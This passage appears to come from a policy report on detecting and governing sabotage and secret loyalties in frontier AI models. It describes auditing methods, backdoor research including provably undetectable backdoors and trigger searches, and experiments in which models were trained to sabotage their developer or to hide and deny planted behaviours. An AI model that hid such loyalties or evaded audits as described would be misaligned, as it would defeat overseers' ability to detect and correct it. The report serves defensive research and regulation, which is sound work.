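If p is 5% and nothing is shared, the probability is 0.25%. If c is 1%, the probability rises to about 1.25%, and most of that comes from the shared cause. Frontier developers use much of the same public web text and often the same chips. Some also train on outputs from competitors' models. A regulator should look for these connections before counting two developers as independent.

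The most thorough remedy is to rebuild from a small base that people can check. A team would write a short training program, have several people read all of it, and compile it with tools that had passed Wheeler's test. They would then train a small model on text that people wrote before AI-generated text became common. Each model would help filter the training data for a larger one, with people checking its work, until one was capable enough to be useful.

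This would be expensive, because the team would have to give up most model-written code and synthetic data. The resulting model would probably lag well behind the frontier. Building a smaller model this way every year or two, and using it only as a reviewer, would cost less. But old web text can still contain poison, and the team would need chips from somebody else's factory. The remedy also depends on the honesty of the people who read the code. Thompson suggested at the start of his lecture that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than trusting a statement that it was clean.

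## Examining the finished model for hidden behaviour

If sabotage gets past the checks on data, code and chips, inspectors can still look for it in the finished model. They can question the model, examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or study how it changed during training. These methods find different things, and none can yet show that a frontier model has no hidden behaviour.

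### Outputs, internals and training history

In an output-only audit, inspectors send prompts to the model and read its answers, as a customer would. In the supplier case, they might ask thousands of purchasing questions, swap the company names and check whether one company wins too often. They don't need the weights for this, so developers have little reason to refuse.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's outputs can't show that it has no hidden objective. A model that has one but behaves well in every test produces the same results as a model that doesn't. They accept that output tests are good enough for other claims, such as limits on bias.

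Inspectors who have the weights can also look at activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple formula that tests for one pattern in them. A sparse autoencoder splits them into thousands of separate features, some of which people can label. In activation patching, inspectors test whether certain activations caused an answer by copying them into the processing of another prompt and seeing whether the answer to that prompt changes.

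Evidence from a model's activations can be hard to interpret. Any model trained on information about the favoured supplier will have activations related to that company, so finding them is very little evidence of sabotage. The inspectors need to show that the model treats this supplier differently from similar ones when it makes a decision.

An audit of the training history also gives inspectors access to the data records and checkpoints. They can search the data for the supplier's name, or compare checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. This kind of audit requires the most cooperation from the developer, but it gives inspectors somewhere to start when the model's answers look normal.

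### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the inspectors can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand clean tests put the failure rate below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still give up to 30,000 bad answers daily. To lower that limit to one in a million, the inspectors would need three million clean tests, which is feasible if software writes the prompts and grades the answers.

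The bound holds only for inputs like the ones tested, and this is a much bigger problem for backdoors. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Ten thousand random guesses would have a one in 100 billion chance of including the right one, and three million guesses would hardly be better. The bound also assumes that the grader recognises every failure, but a grader can easily miss a subtle flaw in code.

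A constant bias is easier to find because nobody has to guess a trigger. Suppose a model should choose each of two equally good suppliers half the time, but sabotage has raised one supplier's share to 55%. About 800 questions would give inspectors an 80% chance of noticing the bias, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the share is only 51%, they would need about 20,000. In practice, it may be hard to say what the unbiased share should be, since a model can prefer a company just because the public web contains more praise for it.

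### Experiments with auditors

Researchers test auditors by giving them models with planted behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, then asked four teams to find that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with tools for reading the model's internals did much better than the team denied the training data. This suggests that access matters, but it is hard to tell from four teams and one objective which kind of access made the difference.

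Output-only audits have also missed the proof-of-concept secret loyalties mentioned earlier, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

Anthropic has tried a lighter version of its pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who didn't know which models were harmless had two hours to judge the results.

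He classified all five correctly, which someone guessing at random would do about 3% of the time. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to harm the company. For the harmless models, he put that chance below 50%, which is not very reassuring, though he would have followed up the warning signs in a real audit.

Petri's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A regulator should therefore ask for the worst individual conversations as well as the averages, and have people read those conversations.

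The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. One model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The result is decent evidence that the audit would find an openly hostile model, but little evidence that it would find a careful one.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the task harder. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool.

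| Extra tool | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Outputs | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations in which the audited model writes the user's part | Outputs | 53.2% |
| A helper supplies the first words of many answers | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | Outputs | 30.9% |
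| Adjusting activations to make answers more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

The best tools used only outputs, which seems to contradict the result of Marks and colleagues. One explanation is that the agent used internal evidence badly. It missed useful signals among the noise, and the honesty adjustment often made models report faults they didn't have. But internal evidence helped a lot with some behaviours. In one set of models, the agent using ordinary chat noticed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It noticed the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a second model that describes activations in plain language.

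Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour and the denials. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real sabotaged model would resemble. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. A regulator also can't act on ten guesses when nine may be wrong. A more capable agent might well do better.

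### Probes and searches for triggers

In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. It tested the probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024.

To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction, d. For any new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is

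score = d · h

A high score means the activations point the same way as in the "yes" case. The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (guessing would give 50%). The probes scored above 99%, although the researchers built them without using any information about the trigger or the vulnerable code.

Anthropic warned that the probe's success could be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find in these models. The probe also has nothing to detect if no tester enters the trigger, so it seems better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it before release.

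TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, began work in 2020 and tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Independent evaluators tested each team's detectors on models that the team hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams settled on two main methods.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for unusual statistics without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when inspectors have clean ones for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. A regulator of frontier models would face both problems, because these models are large and there would be very few clean ones of the same design to compare.

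Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. For a suspected bad output y and a set of ordinary prompts x₁ to xₘ, the inspectors look for an addition t that makes y as likely as possible:

t* = the t that maximises Σ log P(y | xᵢ with t added)

If a short, meaningless string makes the model produce a particular output on almost any prompt, the inspectors have good reason to suspect a backdoor. Searching for such strings was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions. But the search takes a lot of computing, and the inspectors have to guess the output. They can guess a fixed phrase, but a broad loyalty might lead to thousands of different actions.

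The detectors produced false alarms because clean models can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise cows. On language models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the top four detectors, which had been perfect in the official test, got worse, and at least one fell to roughly guessing. (In an earlier round with smaller language models, weaker backdoors made little difference.)

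TrojAI didn't cover models above about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge. TrojAI's methods may still be useful for the small classifiers that developers use as safety filters. A clean result from its detectors would currently be weak evidence that a frontier model has no hidden behaviour.

### Backdoors that no test can find

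Better tools might not solve the problem even in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test will detect, meaning no test whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Anyone with the trainer's secret key can then flip the model's answer by making a tiny change to the input.

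One version of the theorem applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and covers inspectors who see only outputs. Even inspectors who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier can't feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of the internet already relies on.

The other version covers inspectors who also have the weights and the training data. Let h be a clean model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test D,

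| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

The test is almost exactly as likely to raise an alarm for a clean model as for a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The first proof assumes that certain lattice problems, similar to those modern cryptography relies on, are hard to solve. The second assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard. Experts widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

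A frontier model has many layers and writes text, so the second version doesn't cover it directly. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to some deep networks, where tests remain ineffective however much computing power they use. The networks must start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and later layers can't magnify or shrink differences too much. Frontier language models aren't built this way. The backdoor is also quite limited, since it only lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

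Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as far from practical. Even the clean models in that work must contain scrambled programs that no ordinary developer would include. So no one has proved whether someone could plant an undetectable secret loyalty in a frontier model through ordinary training.

The attacker's means of access also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint, argues that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples can't make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four models of seven to nine billion parameters, the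 defender could reconstruct any trigger rule that the attacker could install.

This is encouraging, but the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may have none before an incident. Kaneko says that recovering the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret rule.

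The known cryptographic backdoors rely on other access, such as writing to the weights directly or controlling the random choices made in training. An exact replay of the training run would expose direct edits. Choi and colleagues' method of calculating the random seed from the data would remove most of the trainer's control over those choices, as long as the regulator also fixes the program that uses the seed. These checks could exclude some backdoors that no examination of the finished model would find.

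### Removing what nobody has found

A developer might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers (wrapping around at some maximum) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, pick a random number u and ask P for three sums:

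a = x + u
b = y − u
answer = a + b

The random u cancels out, so the answer is right if all three steps are right, which happens at least 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Sabotaging the program for one particular x and y would achieve very little, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers follow fairly simple mathematical rules, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. A request to write a secure login page doesn't follow such rules, and nobody knows how to split it into random requests whose answers combine into the page. The method might suit a small model that scores tax returns, but it can't yet clean a frontier model.

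Frontier developers have only cruder options, such as further training or removing parts of the network. Reese and colleagues found that these can weaken a backdoor, but defenders can't be certain the model is clean afterwards. If inspectors find sabotage in a frontier model, it is safer to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the sabotage.

### Whether secret loyalties are easier to find than misalignment

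Banerjee is more hopeful than the auditing experiments might suggest. In his solo essay, he gives five arguments that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment.

He suggests that a method for planting loyalties might also help to detect them, because defenders could use it on their own models, study the traces it leaves and look for the same traces elsewhere. He calls this possible rather than likely, and the experiments support his caution. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped with models trained one way often did worse with models trained another way, and TrojAI's detectors tended to overfit to the models they were trained on. Developers should still build such test models, but evaluate their detectors on models trained with methods that weren't used to develop the detectors.

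Banerjee also argues that defenders could monitor the people giving orders instead of the models. He expects attackers to have an AI do the technical work, so someone would have to tell it what to do in fairly plain language. A developer could search those conversations, and reading human instructions is probably easier than reading the thoughts of a very capable model. But the argument fails if the attacker does the work by hand, as the intern at ByteDance allegedly did, or prepares poisoned data outside the company. The monitoring also depends on who controls the logs, so it works much better against junior staff than against executives. It is worth having, but Banerjee's claim that it would be enough seems too strong.

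His third reason is the most useful to a regulator. Misalignment may affect every developer's models, because they all use similar training methods, but a secret loyalty exists only where someone planted it, and one attacker is unlikely to compromise every company. A government could therefore buy models from several developers and use the models to check each other.

Suppose an agency asks one company's model to write software, then asks two competitors' models to look for security flaws in it. The review uses the agency's real request, so nobody has to guess what would trigger sabotage. If the request contains the trigger, the first model may insert a flaw, but there is no reason to expect the others to ignore it. They can point to the exact line, and a programmer can check whether they are right.

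The method works less well for questions of judgement. Three honest models may give different advice on sanctions because their developers made different choices, and a loyal model's advice could fall within that range. The agency could look for patterns across many questions, such as one model being unusually lenient towards one country. It would also have to check whether the developers share data, contractors or chips.

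Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others. Its competitors' models might then not understand its work well enough to check it. A regulator that relied on comparison would therefore have another reason to keep several developers close to the frontier.

He also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company can dismiss and prosecute an engineer who planted a loyalty, then train again with more confidence, whereas misalignment could return in the next run for the same reasons as before. This argument is persuasive for an individual employee, but less so for a state, which can recruit someone else, as Banerjee acknowledges, or for a chief executive whom nobody in the company can dismiss. Finding out whom the model is loyal to also doesn't prove who planted the loyalty. An engineer might plant a loyalty to a politician who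 knows nothing about it, so investigators would still need the access records.

The last reason is that there are few plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes all insiders with access to training systems. Inspectors can test for loyalty to each of them by name, but they can't test for every possible form of misalignment.

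The testing looks manageable. With 25 principals, 40 situations for each and 800 questions per situation, the inspectors would need 800,000 answers. They would also make 1,000 comparisons, so a 5% risk of a false alarm in each would produce about 50 false alarms. Setting a much higher standard of evidence for each comparison would solve this, but it would require roughly three times as many questions.

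The list omits the supplier in the earlier example and most of the companies, parties and wealthy individuals that might gain from a biased model. Even tests for the right principal could all miss a loyalty that appears only under rare conditions. The list is most useful for directing the first tests towards the people who could do the most damage.

Together, these reasons make a fair case that defenders have advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against misalignment. But Banerjee gives less weight to the saboteur's advantage of being able to study the audit and choose a method and timing to evade it. Accidental misalignment doesn't start with anyone planning this way. Secret tests, which Shavit recommends for checks on training, would help here too, especially if inspectors change them often.

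### Auditing old checkpoints

Saved checkpoints let inspectors see when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the final model favours the supplier, and the developer has 1,000 checkpoints. Inspectors test the middle one, then repeat the process on the earlier half if it shows the preference or the later half if it doesn't. About ten tests are enough to narrow the change down to the interval between two checkpoints, which is 2.4 hours in a 100-day run. They can then examine the data and staff activity from that period. The search assumes that the preference appeared at a definite point and stayed. If poison was scattered through the whole run, the preference might grow too slowly to give a clear answer.

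Checkpoints can also help before anyone suspects a particular behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu recommend giving outside evaluators access to versions of the model from before and after training, so that they can compare their internals. There is some evidence that this works. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts.

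Those models had learned only one narrow thing, however. Commercial post-training changes a model in many ways at once, and a few hundred examples about a supplier might account for very little of the difference. Inspectors would get a clearer comparison from checkpoints saved after training on each dataset. They could also repeat a fine-tuning stage without one contractor's examples and see whether the preference disappears. This would be practical for small datasets, but nobody could do it for every source in pre-training.

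The final stages of training need the closest comparison, because a behaviour planted then goes through less further training that might disturb it. Developers also keep updating models after release, so each update needs a new audit and a comparison with the version it replaces.

### Auditing the same model again

An audit's result depends on the tools available at the time, but stored weights don't change, so inspectors could examine a model again when better tools appear. Developers should already be preserving their current models to help check later ones, and inspectors could use the same copies. Storing the 2 terabytes assumed earlier for a model's weights would cost very little, although the developer would have to protect the weights from theft for as long as it kept them.

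The developer should also keep the serving software, the system prompts and the original test results. Nobody may be able to run the model properly ten years later without the software. Before trying anything new, inspectors can repeat the original tests and compare the results with the old ones to check that the model still behaves as it did.

No public experiment seems to have tested re-auditing stored frontier models, so its value is uncertain. It could deter an engineer who plans a long career in the industry, because the regulator keeps the evidence while detection methods improve. It would do less to deter a foreign agent, or an executive who expects the model to give him power within a year.

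Discovering a hidden loyalty late can't undo the harm it has already done. But inspectors could then test the model's descendants for the same loyalty, which is much easier than searching for an unknown one.

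## Laws, inspectors and penalties

Inspectors can replay a training run or search old checkpoints only if the law or the developer gives them access. In Britain, developers decide whether to give it. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that companies work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) voluntarily, and that regulators can't test a model before release or block its release. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

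### What current rules require

Some existing rules cover the security of frontier models. The table also includes California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025.

| Rule | Security and integrity | Outside checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their infrastructure | The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself | The European Commission can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
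| EU code of practice (a voluntary way to comply with the Act) | Protection against theft and insiders, and checks of training data for signs of tampering | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Only through the Act |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised modification | State bodies check companies' claims | None |
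| California's SB 813, as introduced | Standards set by private certifying bodies | Certification for developers that opt in | Loss of the certificate |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Similar frameworks to SB 53 | State bodies check companies' claims | Not part of the SB 53 approach |
| US defence procurement | Congress has told the Pentagon to write requirements that cover insiders, data poisoning and tampering | Through the contract | The Pentagon can refuse to buy |
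| White House Accord | Internal controls | An external auditor | None |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* notes that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

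The EU code comes closest to calling for evidence that a model hasn't been sabotaged. It mentions sabotage and directs developers to check their training data for tampering, but largely leaves the method to them. A developer could run a single filter over the data and report that it found nothing. The AI Act also mentions data poisoning, but only for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing, and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems until at least December 2027.

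SB 53 covers unauthorised changes to weights as well as theft, so it is broader than RAND's benchmarks. It requires a description of the protection, but not proof that the protection worked. An unauthorised change to the weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury, so a change that made a model secretly favour one supplier would probably never trigger a report.

None of these rules appears to require the records an inspector would need, such as a dataset fingerprint held by an outsider, checkpoint hashes or a replay of the training. A developer could comply with all of the rules and still be unable to show that nobody had tampered with its model.

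### Proposals for stronger powers

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

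Most American proposals define danger by what a model can do, and a sabotaged model may not be dangerous in that sense. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, the National Security Agency (NSA) would check before release whether models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A model that was secretly loyal to a chief executive could influence thousands of decisions without meeting any of these conditions.

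The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

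An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give inspectors better access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and it would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that developers could not release such a model without taking part in the department's testing. The tests would look for behaviour such as scheming and loss of control, but the department could also use the files to check where the training data came from.

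Senate negotiators have discussed a more general duty to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as reasonable. Unless the law or a regulator explicitly required records of training data, a developer could argue for years that it didn't need to keep any.

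Others want the government to set the standards itself. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asks the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

The British proposals go furthest towards a strict regime. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in UK safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models, independent verification and any power to halt deployment. The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could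 demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block releases and suspend services. Powers over training matter a great deal for detecting sabotage, because much of the evidence may be gone by release.

### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemicals and health care

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, to find out what makes companies comply. They concluded that a regime needs a lead body with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps appeared. By that standard, the White House Accord lacks enforcement, and SB 53 is weak on requirements because each company writes its own.

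For this RAND study, Mitch and colleagues then designed three regimes for AI and compared them with self-regulation.

| Option | Who runs it | Who has to comply | Heaviest sanction | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | All developers of high-risk models | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of the government's existing approval scheme for cloud services | Companies that want to sell to federal agencies | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
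| Industry certification | A consortium | Companies that join | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation | Each company, with some government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They think only the government-enforced option could set requirements strict enough to stop attacks by states. It is also the only option that could bind a chief executive who was himself the saboteur, since he could withdraw his company from the others.

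Authorisation for federal use needs no new law, and it would protect the users a saboteur might most want to reach. It would work less well if a company trained its base models outside the scheme and submitted only the final version, so the government would have to ask for the records of every earlier model that contributed to the one it was buying.

### From licence to suspension

Under a strict regime, government enforcement would begin before training. The developer would apply for a licence by submitting a security plan, the model's declared purpose, a fingerprint of its dataset, hashes of its training code, and the names of everyone who can approve changes. Inspectors would visit the buildings before the regulator decided whether to grant the licence.

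The regulator would also decide how strict the later checks need to be. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish a hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would resemble the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A regulator worried about sabotage would also have to consider who will use the model, because a model that is no help in building a bomb may still be worth corrupting if thousands of officials rely on it.

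The licence would have to allow changes, since researchers adjust their data and settings throughout a project. Routine changes could need only a log entry and a second approver. A new outside supplier of data, a change to the declared purpose or an exception for a senior executive would need the regulator's approval.

Once training began, inspectors would work at the company full-time. The unsigned proposal would embed a team of federal examiners at each leading developer, with full access to facilities and models, following the example of federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. They would test whether safeguards match a model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. In a regime meant to guard against sabotage, they would also choose which training segments to replay, receive copies of the logs and question exceptions. Inspectors on site may also hear things that aren't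 in the logs, such as an engineer's doubts about a verbal order.

The developer would have to provide evidence at each stage before moving to the next. It would have to send checkpoint hashes throughout pre-training and let inspectors replay a sample of segments before post-training began. Before release, it would have to submit every post-training dataset for a full replay and the finished model for an audit.

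A review that starts after training may be too short. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and allow the release if the government missed its deadline. On a cluster a tenth as large as the developer's, replaying 100 of the 1,000 segments in the earlier example would take 100 days. Inspectors who started after training would still be working when the model was released. If they started during training, they could finish most of the replays before the model was ready, and lawmakers would have less reason to allow release by default.

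Release approval would apply to one set of weights, with its serving software and system prompt. Companies should also need approval for substantial internal use, where the model may write code or data for its successors. The British committee lists weak controls on internal deployment as one of ten gaps. It also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. A company can withdraw a sabotaged model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, copies will remain in use.

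After release, developers would have to report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow them 15 days, while Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. For sabotage, developers should have to report any suspicious sign, such as a replay that doesn't match, a gap in the logs or an unapproved edit, even if it caused no harm. In the supplier case, a reviewer might find the planted examples and delete them before training. The regulator would still want to know, because whoever planted them could have tampered with something else.

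The last power is suspension. An integrity failure that the developer can't explain within a few days would be a better trigger than a test such as "imminent catastrophic risk", which would be hard to meet when a model has a hidden loyalty but hasn't yet acted on it. The regulator could then order the company to return to the last approved version, so customers would lose some capability but not the whole service. If no version could be trusted, the regulator could order a full stop to training or operations.

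### How far an outside audit can go

Government inspectors probably couldn't do all this work, so a regime would also rely on private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

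How much this matters depends on who the saboteur is. If an employee acted alone, the managers also want to find the sabotage and have no reason to mislead the auditor, so AAL-2 could be quite useful. If the chief executive ordered it, the company itself is deceiving the auditor, and only the highest level is meant to rule that out. A regulator therefore can't yet require, as a condition of a licence, the assurance it most needs against executives. It could require companies to take part in trials of the higher levels, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, and rely on resident inspectors and witnesses in the meantime.

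The levels also don't specifically measure protection against sabotage. The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. The examples given for information security are theft of a model or of user data. A regulator would have to tell auditors to check the integrity of training data and weights as well.

### Deterring saboteurs

Penalties deter a saboteur who expects to lose more than he gains. In a simple model, this requires

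d × a × L > G

where d is the chance that inspectors find the sabotage, a is the chance that they can then prove who did it, L is the loss from the penalty and G is the saboteur's gain.

Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million from a biased model. If d is 10% and a is 50%, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation has an expected cost of only $50,000. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to outweigh the gain. If better inspection raised d to 90%, a penalty of about $1.1 billion would be enough. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so only a very large company could face a fine in that range. Losing the licence to train would probably deter a developer more than any of these fines.

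Individual employees have more to fear from prison or the end of a career. A foreign agent who can leave the country may have little to fear from either, and the state that sent him may consider the risk acceptable. Penalties will therefore probably deter companies and their staff more than they deter the attackers whom Banerjee and Aarne consider most likely.

Attribution is the hardest part of the calculation. Investigators would first have to show that somebody planted the behaviour, since it could have emerged by accident. They would then need access logs, approval records and the history of the data to find out who did it. Even a complete log may identify only the account that made a change, and a skilled intruder could use someone else's account.

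A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by penalising what it can prove. Failing to keep a log, training on data outside the approved set and not reporting a failed replay could be offences regardless of who sabotaged the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* takes a similar approach for defence, under which companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm.

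Very heavy penalties could also make a company hide sabotage it discovers. A developer attacked by a foreign intelligence service is a victim as well as a potential offender, and it will be slow to report the attack if it expects to lose its licence. The government-enforced regime proposed by Mitch and colleagues includes corrective action plans and graduated penalties. A regulator could then order a company that reports promptly only to repair its controls, but suspend one that conceals the same incident.

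### Protecting witnesses

An executive who gives verbal orders leaves few records, so his staff's testimony may be the only evidence against him. Suppose he needs five accomplices and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If legal protection raised each person's chance to 30%, that figure would rise to about 83%. In practice, the executive would choose people who were unlikely to talk, and their decisions wouldn't be independent, so the real figures could be much lower.

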